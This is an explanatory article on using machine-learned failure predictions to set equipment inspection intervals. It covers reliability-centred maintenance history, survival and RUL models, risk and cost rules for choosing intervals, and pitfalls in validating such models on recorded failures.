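# Machine-learned inspection intervals: validation, drift and human approval

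## Inspection intervals and where learned models enter

Predictive maintenance is the practice of estimating, from sensor and operating data, when equipment will fail, so that repair can come shortly before the failure. Some operators also use the estimate to settle an older question: how long a machine may run before somebody has to look at it again. The answer is the inspection interval, the longest time, or number of hours or cycles, that equipment may run between two inspections. (A cycle is one repetition of the load that wears the part, such as one flight.)

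Inspections work because many parts show signs of trouble before they fail. Tyre tread wears down, a crack lengthens, or a bearing starts to vibrate. If the interval between inspections is too long, a defect develops into a failure before anyone sees it. Too short an interval uses extra labour and takes the machine out of use, and a technician who opens up a sound machine can leave it in worse condition. Engineers had a method for balancing these risks decades before they had machine-learned models, which are programs fitted to records of past sensor readings and failures.

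### The basic terms, on one pump

*An Analysis of Barriers Preventing the Widespread Adoption of Predictive and Prescriptive Maintenance in Aviation* (Teubert, Pohya and Gorospe, 2023) uses a simplified centrifugal pump to show how a fixed rule works. An operator who accepts a 1% risk of failure rebuilds the pump every 17 months, so 99 out of 100 pumps are rebuilt earlier than necessary.

Suppose a technician can measure vibration at the pump's bearing, and a worn bearing shows up in the measurement six months before it seizes. (These figures and the next few are invented for illustration.) Those six months are the P-F interval, the time from when a defect can first be detected to when it causes functional failure. P stands for potential failure, a physical condition indicating that failure is coming, and F for functional failure, the point at which the pump no longer meets its performance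 standard. How often to inspect depends on the P-F interval. As a general example, Maintenance World, a trade publication, sets the inspection interval at half the P-F interval. The pump's average life matters much less here, because the technician can't use it to work out how long before failure a bearing defect will be detectable.

Probability of detection is the chance that one inspection finds a defect that is present and detectable. If it is 0.8 and the operator needs two months' notice to arrange a repair, inspections every two months give two useful chances to find the worn bearing. Both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, if the misses are independent. Inspections every four months give only one useful chance, which raises the probability of a miss to 0.2. Lengthening an approved interval in this way is called an escalation. In this example, the longer interval alone makes a missed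 defect five times as likely.

Remaining useful life, or RUL, is the time a component can still run before it fails or reaches a set limit. A model using the vibration record might estimate a particular bearing's RUL at five months, with a range around that figure. Health monitoring is the whole chain of sensors, data transmission and analysis used to judge equipment condition. A maintenance credit is permission to replace, reduce or postpone an approved task because health monitoring covers its purpose. For example, the operator might fit a permanent vibration sensor and be allowed to skip every second visit because of it.

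### From fixed overhaul times to reliability-centred maintenance

Early industry mostly ran machines until they broke. *From Corrective and Preventive Maintenance to Prognostics* (Apeiranthitis, Drosos and colleagues, 2026) reports that repair after failure can still make up 40 to 50% of maintenance activity in many industries. Airlines moved early to "hard-time" maintenance, in which they removed every unit from the aircraft at a set age for complete disassembly and overhaul. They reasoned that because mechanical parts wear out, more frequent overhaul should mean fewer failures.

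Airline failure data did not support this. The standard account is *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), which two United Airlines engineers wrote for the US Department of Defense. By the late 1950s maintenance had become expensive enough for airlines to re-examine it, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had found that no feasible change in overhaul schedules controlled the failure rate of certain engines. A joint task force of 1960 concluded that reliability and overhaul times were not necessarily connected.

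The explanation depends on the conditional probability of failure, the chance that a unit that has reached a given age will fail in the next stretch of use. Nowlan and Heap calculate it for the Pratt & Whitney JT8D-7 jet engine. Of all engines entering service, 69.2% reached 1,000 hours without failure, and 5.3% failed in the next 200 hours. An engine that had survived to 1,000 hours therefore had a 0.053 / 0.692 = 7.7% chance of failing in those 200 hours. If this probability climbs steeply at some age, overhauling units just before that age prevents failures. If it stays flat, an overhauled unit is no safer than the one it replaces, and may be less safe because failures are often more frequent just after overhaul.

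United Airlines drew such curves for many components over a period of years. For 89% of the items, the curve had no wear-out zone. Another 5% became steadily more likely to fail as they aged, but with no identifiable age at which wear-out began. Only 6% showed pronounced wear-out. The "bathtub" curve, with high failure rates at the start and end of life, fitted 4%. Apeiranthitis and colleagues still present the bathtub curve as the basic rationale for predictive maintenance, although it fitted few of United's components. However, the figures describe one airline's components half a century ago, so the exact shares can't be assumed to hold for pumps or trains.

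Even where age affects failure rates, a fixed limit can add more scheduled removals than it prevents failures. With no age limit, a million hours of JT8D-7 operation sent about 552 failed engines to the shop. A 2,000-hour limit would have cut failures to about 416 but added 302 scheduled removals, raising total shop visits to 718.

Reliability-centred maintenance, the method that Nowlan and Heap set out, starts from the consequences of each failure. Does it threaten safety? Does it disrupt operation, or cost only the repair? Or is it hidden, so that the crew will not notice it until a second failure exposes it? Only then does the analyst choose a task for the particular way in which the part fails, its failure mode. There are four tasks to choose from:

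- inspect the item for potential failures (an "on-condition" task)
- rework it at a set age
- discard it at a set age
- test a hidden function to find out whether it has already failed

If none of them works, the item needs a redesign when its failure would threaten safety, but letting it fail may be the right choice when the only loss would be money.

Nowlan and Heap prefer the on-condition task wherever it applies, because it removes only the units that show trouble. It applies when reduced resistance to failure is detectable, the analyst can define a clear potential-failure condition, and the warning time is reasonably consistent. The last condition is demanding. In their metal fatigue example, the engineer has to know how fast a visible crack grows before choosing an interval that leaves ample opportunity to catch it.

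An interval of this kind can vary with a part's condition, even without a computer model. Hot gas gradually burns away the nozzle guide vanes in the Boeing 747's engine. United's instructions called for a first internal inspection at 600 hours and the next after another 600, 200, 75 or 30 hours, depending on how large the burned area had grown.

New equipment has no failure record, so the first intervals have to be conservative, and the operator revises them as service experience comes in. Nowlan and Heap call this age exploration, and most intervals were lengthened this way before machine learning. The savings could be large. United spent 66,000 working hours on major structural inspections of the Boeing 747 before the interval reached 20,000 flight hours, while the smaller Douglas DC-8 had needed more than 4 million under the older policies. The first DC-8 programme listed 339 items for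 scheduled overhaul, and the later DC-10 programme listed seven. Nowlan and Heap say reliability did not suffer, though their own airline had helped to create the method.

The method is still official practice. The US Department of Defense reissued its manual on it in February 2024, and WBDG, a building design guide, sets out the same reasoning about the probability of failure at specific ages.

### The oil-debris example

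Rajamani's 2025 conference paper, *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation*, has an example that shows clearly what health monitoring adds to this scheme. (IVHM, integrated vehicle health management, is one of several industry names for health monitoring.) The bearings of a jet engine can spall, meaning that small pieces of metal break off their surfaces and enter the oil. A magnetic chip detector in the oil line collects the pieces. Every 100 engine flight hours, a technician inspects the magnet and judges whether the amount of metal on it is within limits.

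The engine manufacturer then installs an oil debris monitor, which continuously estimates the amount of debris in the flowing oil and sends an alert when it passes a threshold. With the monitor in place, the manufacturer determines that the magnet inspection can wait until 500 hours. The operator does one inspection instead of five, and Rajamani puts the maintenance credit at 400 engine flight hours. This arrangement is a hybrid of monitoring and inspection. If the manufacturer drops the magnet inspection altogether, the monitor becomes a full alternative to it. When a monitor is designed into the engine from the start, there is no older task to compare it with, and the industry uses the term "airworthiness credit".

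The example involves no machine learning; the monitor compares a quantity with a threshold. The figures illustrate the bookkeeping, and Rajamani offers no failure data for the step from 100 hours to 500, which is the difficult part in practice.

When a monitor raises no alert, the bearing may be healthy or the sensor may be dead. Rajamani describes health monitoring as a sequence of sensing, acquisition, transmission, analysis and action, and a break at any point can stop the alert. The monitor may then have what Nowlan and Heap call a hidden failure. They give the example of a hidden function that fails on average once in 2,000 hours and is tested every 500. Its chance of surviving from one test to the next is 0.78, so on average it is available about (1.00 + 0.78) / 2 = 89% of the time. A debris monitor with that failure rate, no self-test, and a technician's check only at the 500-hour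 visit would be out of action for about a ninth of its life without anyone knowing. Rajamani treats safeguards against the monitor's own failure as critical, since relying on its advice can delay maintenance.

### Four uses of a model

A learned model could replace the simple threshold in four ways that differ greatly in risk. The table applies each to the oil system, with invented hours for the second and third.

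| Use of the model | On the oil system | If the model misses a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Raising an extra alert | The model watches the debris data; the magnet inspection stays at 100 hours | The inspection at 100 hours can still find the debris |
| Advancing an inspection | A suspicious trend brings the inspection forward to hour 40 | The inspection still takes place at hour 100 |
| Postponing an inspection | One engine with clean readings runs on to hour 300 | Nobody inspects that engine at hours 100 and 200 |
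| Changing the fleet's interval | Every engine moves to 500 hours | Nobody inspects any engine at hours 100 to 400 |

When a model only adds alerts or moves inspections earlier, the old schedule remains the upper limit on the interval. Even if the model misses every defect, the operator is roughly as safe as before it was installed, though safety may fall somewhat as people adapt to the model. Teubert and colleagues warn that trusting a predictive system beyond its capabilities can lead to unexpected failures, and a technician who has come to rely on the alerts may inspect the magnet less carefully. False alarms take engines out of service, and the unnecessary work they lead to can cause early failures like those that followed the old overhauls.

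Letting a model postpone inspections removes the upper limit on the time between them. Suppose that a spalling bearing sheds detectable metal for 250 hours before it fails. Inspections every 100 hours would fall within that period at least twice. With inspections every 500 hours, half of all such defects would begin and end in failure between inspections, if they start at random times, and the model would be the only protection against those failures. When the model only added alerts, scheduled inspections could still catch defects it missed, so a good record in that role is weak evidence that it can safely postpone inspections.

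If a change to the fleet's inspection interval is mistaken, the mistake affects every engine at once. The new interval applies until somebody revises it, even to engines that work in hotter or dustier places than the engines used to estimate it. By contrast, a postponement for a single engine depends on that engine's recent readings, and the next bad reading can cancel it.

### What operators use today

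Extra alerts have been in service the longest. In 1973 the FAA required airlines to monitor engine rotor imbalance, and Rajamani counts engine vibration monitoring among the first applications of health monitoring in aviation. He writes that airlines introduced most of the health monitoring functions on today's aircraft because they save money, and could do so without much regard to regulation because most of them have no effect on safety.

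Bringing work forward when there is evidence of deterioration is also established practice, as the guide-vane rule shows. Prediction is most advanced for jet engines, which Teubert and colleagues attribute to maintenance contracts. Engine manufacturers typically maintain their engines for a fixed price per flight hour, so they keep the money that better predictions save.

The documented cases of postponed inspections and longer intervals in service come from health monitoring in general, so they should not be counted as successes for machine learning. Among recent applications of the principles for obtaining credit, Rajamani mentions two structural monitoring systems at Delta's maintenance division, one for the rear pressure bulkhead of the Boeing 737 and one for Wi-Fi antenna installations.

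Learned models appear to be used in these two roles mostly in research. Teubert and colleagues consulted 24 specialists and found in 2023 that airlines still relied mainly on repair after failure and on fixed rules. With a few exceptions, what companies called predictive maintenance was simple trend-watching, and some was ordinary condition-based maintenance under a new label. Prediction models often did well in the laboratory but poorly in operation, and those that used machine learning were especially hard to validate. Prediction had some success with wind turbines and in the oil and gas industry, where conditions are more repeatable than in flight. The survey is more than three years old, and practice may well have changed since, because FAA guidance on health monitoring issued in 2022 was already encouraging airlines to explore predictive methods.

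## How a model turns condition data into an interval

Most learned maintenance models predict when a part will fail. People choose a separate rule that turns that prediction into an inspection interval. An interval can be too long because the model overestimates the part's life, or because the rule allows more risk than anybody intended.

### From sensor records to a health indicator

A model of this kind learns from sensor histories and maintenance records. The modeller uses the failure dates in the records to label every earlier day with the RUL the part had then. For example, a gearbox that failed on day 1,145 had an RUL of 145 days on day 1,000.

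In the preprint *Probabilistic forecasting of wind turbine remaining useful life using conformalised quantile regression* (2026), Eftekhari Milani, Zappalá and colleagues apply these steps to records from a Texas wind farm of 100 turbines, covering 2009 to 2019. Six turbines with identical gearbox configurations had bearing failures, the earliest after 734 days and the latest after 1,608.

The turbines' control systems stored ten-minute averages of temperature, power, rotor speed and wind speed. The team discarded readings from idle turbines and obvious sensor errors, about 13% of the data, and averaged the rest by day. Daily averages can hide a brief shock, but gearbox wear usually develops over months or years.

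A bearing may run hot because it is worn or because it is working hard on a hot day. The team therefore trained a neural network to predict the bearing temperature from the other measurements, using at least a year of data from each turbine's healthy period. They used the gap between the measured and predicted temperature, scaled by its normal variation, as a feature, meaning a quantity computed from raw data for a model to use. A second network compressed this feature and the operating conditions into a single health indicator that runs from 0 for a new gearbox to 1 for a failed one.

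The training favoured indicators that only rise, since wear does not normally reverse. That assumption was reasonable here because each failure was the turbine's first gearbox failure, but it would not hold if a gearbox were overhauled mid-life.

A third network took the last 50 days of the indicator and estimated the median RUL, a low value that the true RUL should fall below 10% of the time, and a high value that it should exceed 10% of the time. The low and high values form an 80% prediction interval. The team then checked these intervals on turbines that the network had not trained on, and widened or narrowed them by a fixed amount so that 80% of them contained the true RUL. This correction is known as conformal prediction.

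### One number or a survival curve

Many models, including RUL regression, turn sensor data into a single estimate of remaining life, such as 1,000 hours. Ochella, Shafiee and Sansom (2022), in *An RUL-informed approach for life extension of high-value assets*, point out that errors in the data, the model and the assumed future loads all affect that estimate. An estimate of 1,000 hours could mean "almost certainly between 950 and 1,050" or "anywhere from 300 to 3,000", and these ranges call for very different inspection intervals.

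Survival models return a curve called the survival function, S(t|x), which is the probability that a part survives past time t, given the data x about it. The curve starts at 1 and falls towards 0.

Survival models can also learn from censored records, which end before failure. If a technician removed a working pump at 17 months, its failure time is unknown, but it lasted at least 17 months. In fitting, a failed unit contributes the probability density of failure at its failure time, and a censored unit contributes the survival probability S at the time its record ends. Ordinary RUL regression has no target value for the censored pump, so it leaves the pump out. Where maintenance works well, most records are censored, so regression may discard most of the evidence about long service lives.

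*Unified Evaluation of Predictive Models for Failure Prediction* (Giannoulidis, Iordanis and Tzompanaki, 2026) compared 15 models on data from Scania trucks and from 100 simulated machines. RUL networks designed for time series, not survival models, gave the most accurate predictions on both. The survival models did worst close to failure, where their curves fell too gradually. Errors also matter most there, because predicting 12 days when 2 remain is far more harmful than predicting 210 when 200 remain, though both are wrong by ten days.

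In one example, the survival curve from a random survival forest (an ensemble of decision trees adapted to censored data) still showed about a 77% chance of survival when the machine failed. Giannoulidis and colleagues found that the curves overestimated survival in the same way across samples. They improved the estimates of remaining useful life by tuning the survival level at which a curve counts as predicting failure. The tuned level no longer works as a probability, so an operator couldn't use it to enforce a 1% risk limit.

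The comparison also favoured regression somewhat, because the test set contained only units that eventually failed. To draw curves from the RUL networks, the team gave every prediction the same spread, so these curves can't show which machines' remaining life is more uncertain.

### The risk rule

With a survival curve, the operator can set a limit α on the chance of failure before the next inspection. For a part that has reached age t, the inspection interval is the largest τ for which

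1 − S(t + τ | x) / S(t | x) ≤ α

Dividing by S(t|x) makes the left-hand side a conditional probability of failure. Nowlan and Heap put this probability at 7.7% for a JT8D-7 engine between 1,000 and 1,200 hours, so an operator with a 5% limit would need a shorter interval there. Some models compute a new survival curve that starts at the present for each prediction, so the denominator is 1 and the rule becomes 1 − S(τ|x) ≤ α.

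The effect of age on the interval depends on the shape of the survival curve. A common choice is the Weibull distribution, with S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the time scale and k describes how risk changes with age. If k = 2, the part wears out, and with λ = 10,000 hours and a 1% limit, the rule gives an interval of about 1,000 hours for a new part and only about 100 hours for one that has run for 5,000 hours. If k = 1, the failure rate is constant, and the same λ and limit give about 100 hours at every age.

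*Integrating Survival-Based Aging Models with Data-Driven RUL Prognostics* (Srinivasan, Andresen and colleagues, 2026) combines such an ageing curve with a neural network that uses current sensor readings. The method multiplies the two failure-time distributions, divides by a baseline with a constant failure rate, and rescales the result to sum to 1. On simulated aircraft engines, the combination gave narrower prediction intervals that remained well calibrated. The method assumes that accumulated wear and sensor readings are independent once the part's true health is known. If they share an error, the multiplication counts the same evidence twice, which makes the combined distribution too narrow and can make the inspection interval too long.

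The rule also needs a definition of failure, which can be a maintenance threshold, as Roychoudhury, Sheth and Wassar allow in *Evaluation of Remaining Useful Life Prediction Algorithms* (2026). *From Winding-Fault Geometry to Reliability* (2026), a paper on short circuits in motor windings, defines failure as the first moment the short-circuited fraction of the winding reaches a critical level. The fraction has to stay below that level for the whole interval, because a forecast for the inspection date alone could miss an earlier crossing.

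The limit α applies to one part over one interval, so the total risk can be much larger. An operator who reaches a 1% limit in each of 20 successive intervals accepts about an 18% chance of at least one failure. *Branching out* (2026) describes the common practice of applying a probability threshold to each component separately, without considering the system. If a machine needs all ten of its independent components, a 1% risk for each gives the machine a risk of nearly 10%.

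### Why the spread matters: a worked example

Suppose a model estimates a bearing's remaining useful life (RUL) as lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a normal distribution. The median is 1,000 hours and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.4, the value that *Leaf It to Renewal* (Koutas and Straub, 2025) uses in its simulated predictions. About two thirds of such bearings would fail between 670 and 1,490 hours from now.

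For a 1% risk limit, the operator needs the point that only 1% of these bearings fail to reach. It lies 2.326 standard deviations below the median on the logarithmic scale:

τ = 1,000 × exp(−2.326 × 0.4) ≈ 394 hours

Suppose the median is right but the true log standard deviation is 0.6. The 394-hour point is then 0.931 / 0.6 = 1.55 standard deviations below the median, so the chance of failure before it is about 6%, not the 1% the operator believes. The correct interval for a 1% risk would have been about 248 hours.

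An error in the median also matters. If the true median were 800 hours and the spread were as predicted, the risk at 394 hours would be about 4%. A test of average accuracy would tend to expose that error, but a model with the wrong spread can predict every median correctly and still give a dangerous interval. Calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed failure frequencies, therefore needs its own test.

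Such errors occur in practice. Eftekhari Milani and colleagues cite an earlier model for wind-turbine gearbox pumps whose 97.5% prediction intervals contained the true RUL only about 73% of the time. *Predictive Multiplicity in Survival Models* (2025) describes another problem, cases in which several models' predictions point to conflicting maintenance actions. An operator who consults only one model would not know about the conflict.

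### How far the gearbox predictions go

The wind-turbine team tested its method six times. Each time it held out one turbine, trained on three of the others and used the remaining two to correct the prediction intervals. For comparison, it ran a neural network that predicts remaining useful life (RUL) directly from the sensor signals and had done well on simulated engines.

In the field test, the new method's typical error was on average about 67% lower than the comparison network's, and its 80% prediction intervals were 42% shorter. On simulated engine data it was no more accurate than existing methods, so the gain seems to come from handling noisy field data. The field test included only one competitor, though, and other methods might come closer to the new method's accuracy.

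The remaining errors are large if the predictions are used to set an inspection interval. Averaged over the six turbines, the typical error was still about 159 days and the prediction intervals were about 663 days wide, while the gearboxes lasted between 734 and 1,608 days. The prediction intervals narrowed as failure approached, but for some turbines the errors and intervals remained large even near failure.

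The model did worst on the turbine that failed first, after 734 days. Its prediction intervals contained the true RUL on 76% of days, below the 80% target, compared with 45% for the comparison network. One other turbine fell just short of the target, at 79.6%. The team explains that this early failure was unlike those in the training and correction data. Inspection intervals exist largely to protect against unusually early failures, so the model was weakest in the kind of case where an operator would depend on it most.

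The method's outputs also do not provide a 1% limit, since the lower end of an 80% prediction interval corresponds to a 10% chance of earlier failure. Finding the 1% point would mean estimating a much rarer event, and two correction turbines are too few for that, however many daily readings each supplies. All six test cases ended in failure, so the study does not show how the model treats a gearbox that stays healthy. The study predicted RUL but did not set or test any inspection interval.

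### Minimising expected cost

An operator can instead choose the cheapest policy. Koutas and Straub study decisions about when to replace a part or order a spare. A planned replacement costs c_p, and a replacement after failure costs a larger amount, c_c. In the simplest rule, the operator replaces the part when its chance of failing before the next decision exceeds c_p / c_c. If a replacement after failure costs 100 times as much as a planned one, the threshold is 1%.

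The same comparison can set an inspection interval, with the cost of an inspection in place of c_p, if the inspection reliably prevents the failure. For the lognormal bearing, the 1% threshold again gives 394 hours. If someone estimates the cost of failure at only 20 times the cost of an inspection, perhaps because the estimate leaves out lost production, the threshold rises to 5% and the interval to about 518 hours. At five times the cost of an inspection, the threshold is 20% and the interval is 714 hours. A low estimate of failure cost lengthens the interval without changing the bearing or the model's prediction, so a reviewer who checks only the model would not notice.

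The simple threshold is often a poor choice for replacement decisions, even when the costs are correct. It compares the full price of a planned replacement with the expected cost of failure. But the operator will have to pay for a replacement before long anyway, so waiting saves only a small part of that price. Koutas and Straub therefore use the long-run cost per unit of time, which is the average cost over a part's service life divided by the average length of that life.

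Suppose a planned replacement costs 1 unit, a failure costs 10, the long-run cost is 1 unit per 150 flights, and the operator decides every ten flights. Waiting for one more decision saves 10/150, or about 0.067 units, but costs an extra 9 units if the part fails before then. If we ignore a small correction, waiting is worthwhile only while the chance of failure is below 0.067 / 9, or about 0.7%, compared with 10% under the simple rule.

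With enough data, an operator can find the threshold by trial instead. *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance* (2023) does this for a range of cost ratios on 1,000 hypothetical components with complete failure histories. With a tuned threshold, the simple rule could outperform more elaborate ones. Few operators have records of a thousand failures, and a small sample makes both the estimated cost and the best threshold quite uncertain.

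In its 2016 manual on reliability-centred maintenance, which does not involve machine learning, NAVAIR, the US Naval Air Systems Command, bases the test for an inspection on the consequences of the failure. If the failure affects safety or the environment, the inspection must reduce its probability to an acceptable level, regardless of cost or operational impact. If it affects only costs or operations, the inspection must cost less over the equipment's life than having no preventive maintenance. An operator can combine the two tests by using the risk limit to set the longest permissible interval and cost to choose among shorter ones.

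### Counting the chances to find a defect

The risk rule limits the chance that a part fails before the next inspection. It does not account for whether the inspection will find an existing defect. The engineer needs the P-F interval and the probability of detection to assess that.

NAVAIR uses the formula I = PF / n, where I is the inspection interval, PF is the P-F interval and n is the number of inspections that should fall within it. Reliabilityweb's *RCM on condition task interval determination* explains that n can be based on an acceptable probability of missing the defect. If misses are independent, as in the pump example, n inspections that each find the defect with probability p will all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n.

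In this example, the P-F interval is 600 hours and the detection probability is 90%. In the worst case, the defect becomes detectable just after an inspection. In the last column of the table, the operator also needs 50 hours' notice to arrange a repair.

| Inspection every | Inspections before failure | Chance that all miss | Chance of no usable warning if repair needs 50 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
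| 200 hours | 3 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 300 hours | 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 600 hours | 1 | 10% | 100% |

Lengthening the inspection interval from 200 to 300 hours cuts the number of inspections by a third and makes a missed defect ten times as likely. If the P-F interval shortens in service, the chance of missing a defect rises in a similar way, even though the schedule hasn't changed.

These figures hold only if misses are independent from one inspection to the next. If 5% of defects lie where the technician cannot see them, more inspections will not bring the chance of missing a defect below 5%.

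P-F intervals also vary between parts. In a NAVAIR example, three items have P-F intervals of 650, 700 and 920 hours. For safety-related failures, NAVAIR bases the calculation on the shortest interval. Delay-time models describe this variation with a probability distribution. They treat the moment a defect becomes detectable and the delay until failure as random quantities, and calculate how many defects will turn into failures between inspections.

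With perfect inspections every T hours and defects that start at random times, a defect with a delay of h hours causes a failure with probability 1 − h/T when h is shorter than T, and never otherwise. If an engineer inspected NAVAIR's three items at their average P-F interval, about 757 hours, 14% of defects in the 650-hour item would cause a failure, as would 7% in the 700-hour item and none in the 920-hour item. If the items are equally common, about 7% of all defects would cause a failure despite perfect inspections. Inspecting every 650 hours would prevent all of these failures.

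A learned model can lengthen the interval in this scheme by detecting a defect sooner. NAVAIR notes that the longest interval comes from defining potential failure as the first detectable sign of deterioration. If a model detected the defect 900 hours before failure instead of 600, inspections every 300 hours would give three chances to catch it, provided the inspection itself could find the defect that early. If the technician cannot see the defect until 600 hours before failure, those inspections give only two chances to find it by eye, and the longer interval depends on the model's alert.

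### Learned inspection policies

All of these rules choose only the next interval, although that choice affects what the operator will know later. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, represents the whole sequence of choices. At each step the operator can let the part run, inspect it or repair it, and each action has a cost. The operator cannot directly see the part's true condition, such as sound, defective or failed, and so works with a belief, which is a probability for each condition, and updates it as evidence arrives.

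Suppose a running bearing has an estimated 10% chance of being defective. An inspection finds no defect, using a method that detects 90% of defects and gives no false alarms. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a defect falls to 0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 1.1%. The chance rises again as the bearing runs, until another inspection is worth its cost. The inspection interval therefore results from the policy and changes with each new reading.

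An exact solution is rarely practical, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with the number of components and steps. Reinforcement learning finds an approximate solution by trying many sequences of actions, usually in a simulator, and gradually favouring those that lead to lower total cost. Koutas and Straub report that deep reinforcement learning often matches the best known performance, but needs either a lot of data or an accurate model of how the part deteriorates. They also say that engineers in practice prefer simple rules, such as fixed intervals and probability thresholds, because they can understand them, which is especially important for safety-critical equipment.

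A learned policy still depends on the assumed cost of failure. The threshold rule includes that cost in a ratio that anybody can check, whereas in reinforcement learning it is part of the training reward and affects every interval the policy recommends. A reviewer would have to retrain the policy to see how much a higher failure cost shortens the intervals.

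## Testing the model on recorded failures

An engineer can test an interval model on past records before anyone relies on it. The engineer takes the history of a machine that failed, hides everything after a chosen date before the failure, and has the model choose an interval from the earlier readings. If the machine failed before that interval ended, the model would have missed the failure. The same test on machines that stayed healthy shows how often the model would have called for an inspection too early. Most published tests score only the predicted remaining useful life (RUL), and the score depends heavily on which records the tester keeps and how they are divided.

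### Records that end without a failure

In a well-maintained fleet, most records are censored because technicians replaced the part while it still worked. Some analysts drop these records, and others enter the removal date as a failure date. Both shortcuts distort the estimated life. Suppose two of five pumps failed, at 10 and 14 months, and technicians removed the other three in working order at 20 months. The table shows the results of fitting a lognormal distribution to these invented records in three ways.

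| Treatment of the three removals | Estimated median life | Age by which 1% of pumps fail |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 11.8 months | 8.0 months |
| Count them as failures at 20 months | 16.2 months | 8.5 months |
| Keep them as censored records | 22 months | 5.5 months |

The last row uses the survival likelihood, which for these pumps is

L = f(10) × f(14) × S(20) × S(20) × S(20)

As in other survival models, each failed pump contributes a probability density f to the likelihood L, and each censored pump contributes a survival probability S. A program searches for the curve that maximizes L.

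Both shortcuts lengthen the interval for a 1% risk limit here, even though they make the typical pump look short-lived. Taken alone, failures at 10 and 14 months suggest that pumps wear out at about a year, with almost no risk before month 8. The censored records show that some pumps last much longer, so pump lives must vary widely, which makes very early failures more likely too. In the third fit, the risk of failure by 8 months is over 4%.

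The direction of the error depends on the assumed curve, and five pumps are too few to show which curve is right. If the analyst assumes a constant failure rate, the estimated mean life is the total running time divided by the number of failures. That gives 84 / 2 = 42 months with the censored records and 24 / 2 = 12 months without them, so dropping them would shorten the interval.

Records that start late need a correction as well. If the operator fitted sensors to pumps that were already six months old, any pump that failed earlier is missing from the data, and the analyst has to divide each pump's contribution to the likelihood by S(6). The likelihood also assumes that removal did not depend on the pump's condition. If technicians removed pumps that were about to fail, even the third row overestimates life.

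### Defects that arise between inspections

A technician finds no crack at 500 hours, then finds one at 1,000 hours. The crack became detectable at an unknown time between the two inspections, and statisticians call this interval censoring. If S(t) now stands for the probability that no detectable defect has appeared by age t, this record contributes S(500) − S(1,000) to the likelihood.

If an inspection at 500 hours finds no crack and the next, at 1,000 hours, finds one, the crack appeared at some point between them. An analyst who records it as appearing at 1,000 hours will be 250 hours too late on average, if cracks start at random times in that gap. The error grows with the inspection interval, so after an escalation (a lengthening of the interval) the same parts would seem to stay free of defects for longer, even though they had not changed.

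The technician may also have missed the crack at 500 hours. If an inspection finds a detectable crack with probability p, the contribution becomes

p × [S(500) − S(1,000)] + (1 − p) × p × [1 − S(500)]

The first term covers cracks that appeared after the 500-hour inspection, and the second covers cracks that the technician missed at that inspection and found at the next.

### Keeping test machines out of the training data

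A model can memorise its training records, so testers hold some records back as a test set. They often hold back a second group, the validation set, to choose the model's settings. How they divide the records can matter more than which model they use.

Sensor histories usually enter a model as overlapping windows. If each window holds 30 readings and starts one reading later than the previous window, neighbouring windows share 29 readings. A random split then puts near-copies of the training windows into the test set. Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, measured the effect on vibration data from a bearing run to failure on a test rig. Their network classified how far the bearing was through its life, and it was right 99.9% of the time with a random split of overlapping windows. When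 they cut the record into separate chunks and put each chunk entirely in the training set or the test set, accuracy fell to 30%, roughly what guessing would achieve.

Keeping training and test chunks separate is not enough if they come from the same machine. The team's method allows one simulated jet engine to supply chunks to both sets, so the 84% accuracy the team reports on engine data may be too high.

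Each bearing has its own quirks, and a model can learn to recognise the bearing instead of the fault. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, show this with 48 simulated bearings. They gave each bearing an identifying signal unrelated to its condition and three weak signs of a fault. No method could correctly classify more than 90.3% of samples from the fault signs alone. A simple statistical model exceeded that maximum when the test samples came from bearings it had trained on. It also scored higher than a small decision tree in that test, but the tree did better on new bearings when there were four or more training bearings. This overlap between training and test data, called leakage, can therefore lead an operator to choose the worse model.

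Studies of bearing faults often test models on the same bearings they were trained on. Vieira and colleagues checked 18 papers from 2025, ten of them chosen at random from one journal. Eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition, such as load, and one didn't explain its split. All 18 reported scores above 94%. In earlier studies that moved towards splitting by bearing, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 40–60%. Part of that fall could have come from having fewer bearings to train on, so Vieira and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test bearings, and the gap remained. These studies concern fault diagnosis, but a model that predicts remaining useful life can memorise a machine in the same way.

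Information about the future can also leak in through data preparation. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) uses separate engines for training and testing, but adjusts each engine's readings using the first fifth of its life, a period whose length is unknown until the engine fails. The paper acknowledges this and leaves a rerun with a fixed number of cycles for later work.

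A split by component shows whether the model works on a new machine, but the model may still be trained on records from 2025 and tested on records from 2020. In service it always has to predict the future. A split by date trains the model on records up to a cut-off and tests it on later ones. The tester must then treat any machine still running at the cut-off as censored, even if its failure date is now on file. For a decision about intervals, the most realistic test combines the two splits by using different machines from a later period, but it also leaves the fewest failures in the training and test sets.

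### What the measures miss

Two common scores are mean absolute error, the average size of the errors, and root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight. A model can do well on both and still set dangerous intervals.

Suppose 100 bearings each have at least 300 hours left, and the operator inspects each one after half its predicted remaining useful life. Model A is wrong by 100 hours on every bearing. Model B is wrong by 40 hours on 99 of them, but it predicts 800 hours for a bearing that has 300. Model B has the lower mean absolute error (45 hours against 100) and root mean squared error (64 hours against 100). Yet every inspection under model A comes before failure, while model B schedules one at 400 hours for a bearing that fails at 300.

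Some scores penalise late predictions more than early ones. A common one for simulated jet engines gives a penalty of e^(d/10) − 1 for a prediction d cycles too late and e^(d/13) − 1 for one d cycles too early. An error of 20 cycles adds 6.4 points if late and 3.7 if early. A prediction 50 cycles late adds 147, so a single engine can determine the ranking. The penalty doesn't depend on the life remaining, so a prediction 20 cycles late adds the same number of points with 200 cycles left as with 10. Percentage error, the main RUL measure that Giannoulidis and colleagues use, gives more weight to errors near failure but weights early and late errors equally.

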